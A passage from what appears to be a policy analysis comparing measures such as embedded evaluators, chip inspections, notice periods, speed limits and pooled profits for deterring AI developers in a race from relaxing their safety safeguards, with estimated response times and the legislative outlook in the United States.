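The next table compares how the measures perform against two kinds of lead that are hard to deter, again at a discount rate of 100 per cent a year. The critical lag is 3.8 months for a lead that never fades and 26 days for a lead whose value doubles every four months up to a ceiling.

| Measure | What it changes | Main objection | Lead that never fades | Lead that doubles every four months |
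|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Time to notice and confirm | Secrecy | Deters, with monthly statements | Too slow |
| Chip inspections | Time to notice | Evasion | Deters only if frequent | Too slow |
| Notice period | Time alone in front | Evasion | Deters if the developer gives notice | Deters if the notice covers the whole response |
| Response agreed in advance | Time to decide, certainty | False alarms | Fails alone | Fails alone |
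| Speed limit for all | Growth of the lead | Rivals abroad | Leaves the lead in place | Turns it into a slower-growing or constant lead |
| Shared findings | Carry-over gain | Help for foreign rivals | Works for ideas, not for chips | Works only if sharing is faster than growth |
| Pooled profits | Value of the lead | Antitrust law | Deters if the share is large | Deters if the share is large |
| Fines or blocking | Cost of relaxing | Enforcement | Deters if large or early enough | Deters if large or early enough |

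Evaluators and a speed limit do more together than separately. Evaluators shorten the response time to about 2.6 months, which is still too slow when a lead doubles every four months. A strict speed limit stops the lead from growing but gives rivals no sign that a company has relaxed its safeguards. With both, the lead stays constant and the response comes in time. A limit that holds every company to the same pace leaves the leader ahead permanently, whereas a limit on only the most capable model would let the others catch up.

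If the prize is winner-take-all, any lead lasts until the finish, and relaxing safeguards is unlikely to cause a disaster, then any response that takes time comes too late, even one within the 1.7 months that evaluators and a decision made in advance could achieve together. The remaining options are to stop the developer from relaxing its safeguards or to make finishing first worth less. The second option also sharply lowered the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model.

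The power to stop a developer would require a law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Until such a law is enacted, American developers can rely mostly on measures they adopt alone or by voluntary agreement, which work best against leads that fade.
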